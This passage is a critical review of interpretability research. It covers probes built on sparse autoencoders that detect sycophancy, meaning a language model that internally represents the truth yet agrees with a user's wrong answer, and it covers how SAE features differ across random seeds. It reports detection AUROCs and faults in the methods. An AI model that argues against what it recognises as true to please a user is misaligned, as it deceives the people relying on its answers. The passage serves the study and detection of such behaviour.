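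In the main test, a user confidently gives a wrong answer, and the model has to explain whether the user is right and end with a verdict. Shiromani and colleagues compute one truth score, T, for the correct claim under the neutral prompt, and another, F, from the latents averaged over the model's reply. They put both scores on the same scale and define the hypocrisy gap as H = T − F. A large gap should mean that the model recognises the truth but argues against it.

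The gap predicted agreement with the user only modestly. The table compares the gap's AUROC with those of a low F alone and a baseline that uses the probabilities of the two verdicts before the reply. The baseline scored below 0.5 on all three models, so the table gives the baseline's AUROC with its predictions reversed.

| Model | Hypocrisy gap | Low F alone | Reversed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
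| Gemma, 2B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

F's AUROC of 0.24 on Gemma means that low scores go with sycophancy, so F is informative there, although Shiromani and colleagues call it a poor indicator because its AUROC is below 0.5. Subtracting F to compute the gap assumes this same relationship. On Gemma and Llama, F predicts sycophancy better alone than combined with T, so there is little evidence that comparing the reply with an internal belief helps. Prediction may also be easier for F because it is averaged over the whole reply, including the verdict it is supposed to predict.

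These results don't show that the sparse direction corresponds to t_G or to a difference of means. The encoder is nonlinear, so a weighted sum of latents is not a single direction in activation space, and the paper has no comparison with a truth probe on raw activations. Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have learned correlations specific to its prompt template.

New SAEs trained on a small amount of sycophancy data gave AUROCs of only about 0.53 on the same benchmark. Fine-tuning existing SAEs raised the AUROC to 0.96 on Gemma-7B and 0.94 on Mistral-7B. However, the fine-tuning objective minimises the inner product between a model's latents under the neutral prompt and its latents when it replies under pressure. This pushes the two sets of latents apart, although the paper describes it as aligning them. An SAE trained this way is no longer an unsupervised dictionary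 in which one could discover a truth direction.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

The result of SAE training depends on the random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched latents one to one between the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

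By this standard, only 30% of latents were shared between two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a component of Llama 3 8B. For smaller SAEs on the small model Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on that model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were still easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, higher after longer training, and lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU ones. Delisle and Tan's work on massive activations suggests that part of the mismatch is avoidable in some models.

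If a study finds one latent close to a truth direction, an SAE trained from another seed may have no equivalent. This is hard to check with Lieberum and colleagues' collection. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose in private communication that they started every SAE in it from the same seed, so agreement between two of these SAEs may be partly due to the shared seed. A stronger test would train a second SAE from a different seed and repeat the whole search.

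A second SAE can preserve the information in a latent without having a single latent that matches it. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for true statements, and another has four latents with the same decoder direction, one for each of four topics. If the original latent's squared activation divides equally among the topics, Suvorikova and colleagues' formula gives each narrow latent a firing similarity of only √(1/4) = 0.5 with the original. Together, the four still contribute as much to a truth probe's score as the single latent did. A detector would need all four to cover every topic, since each one works on only its own.
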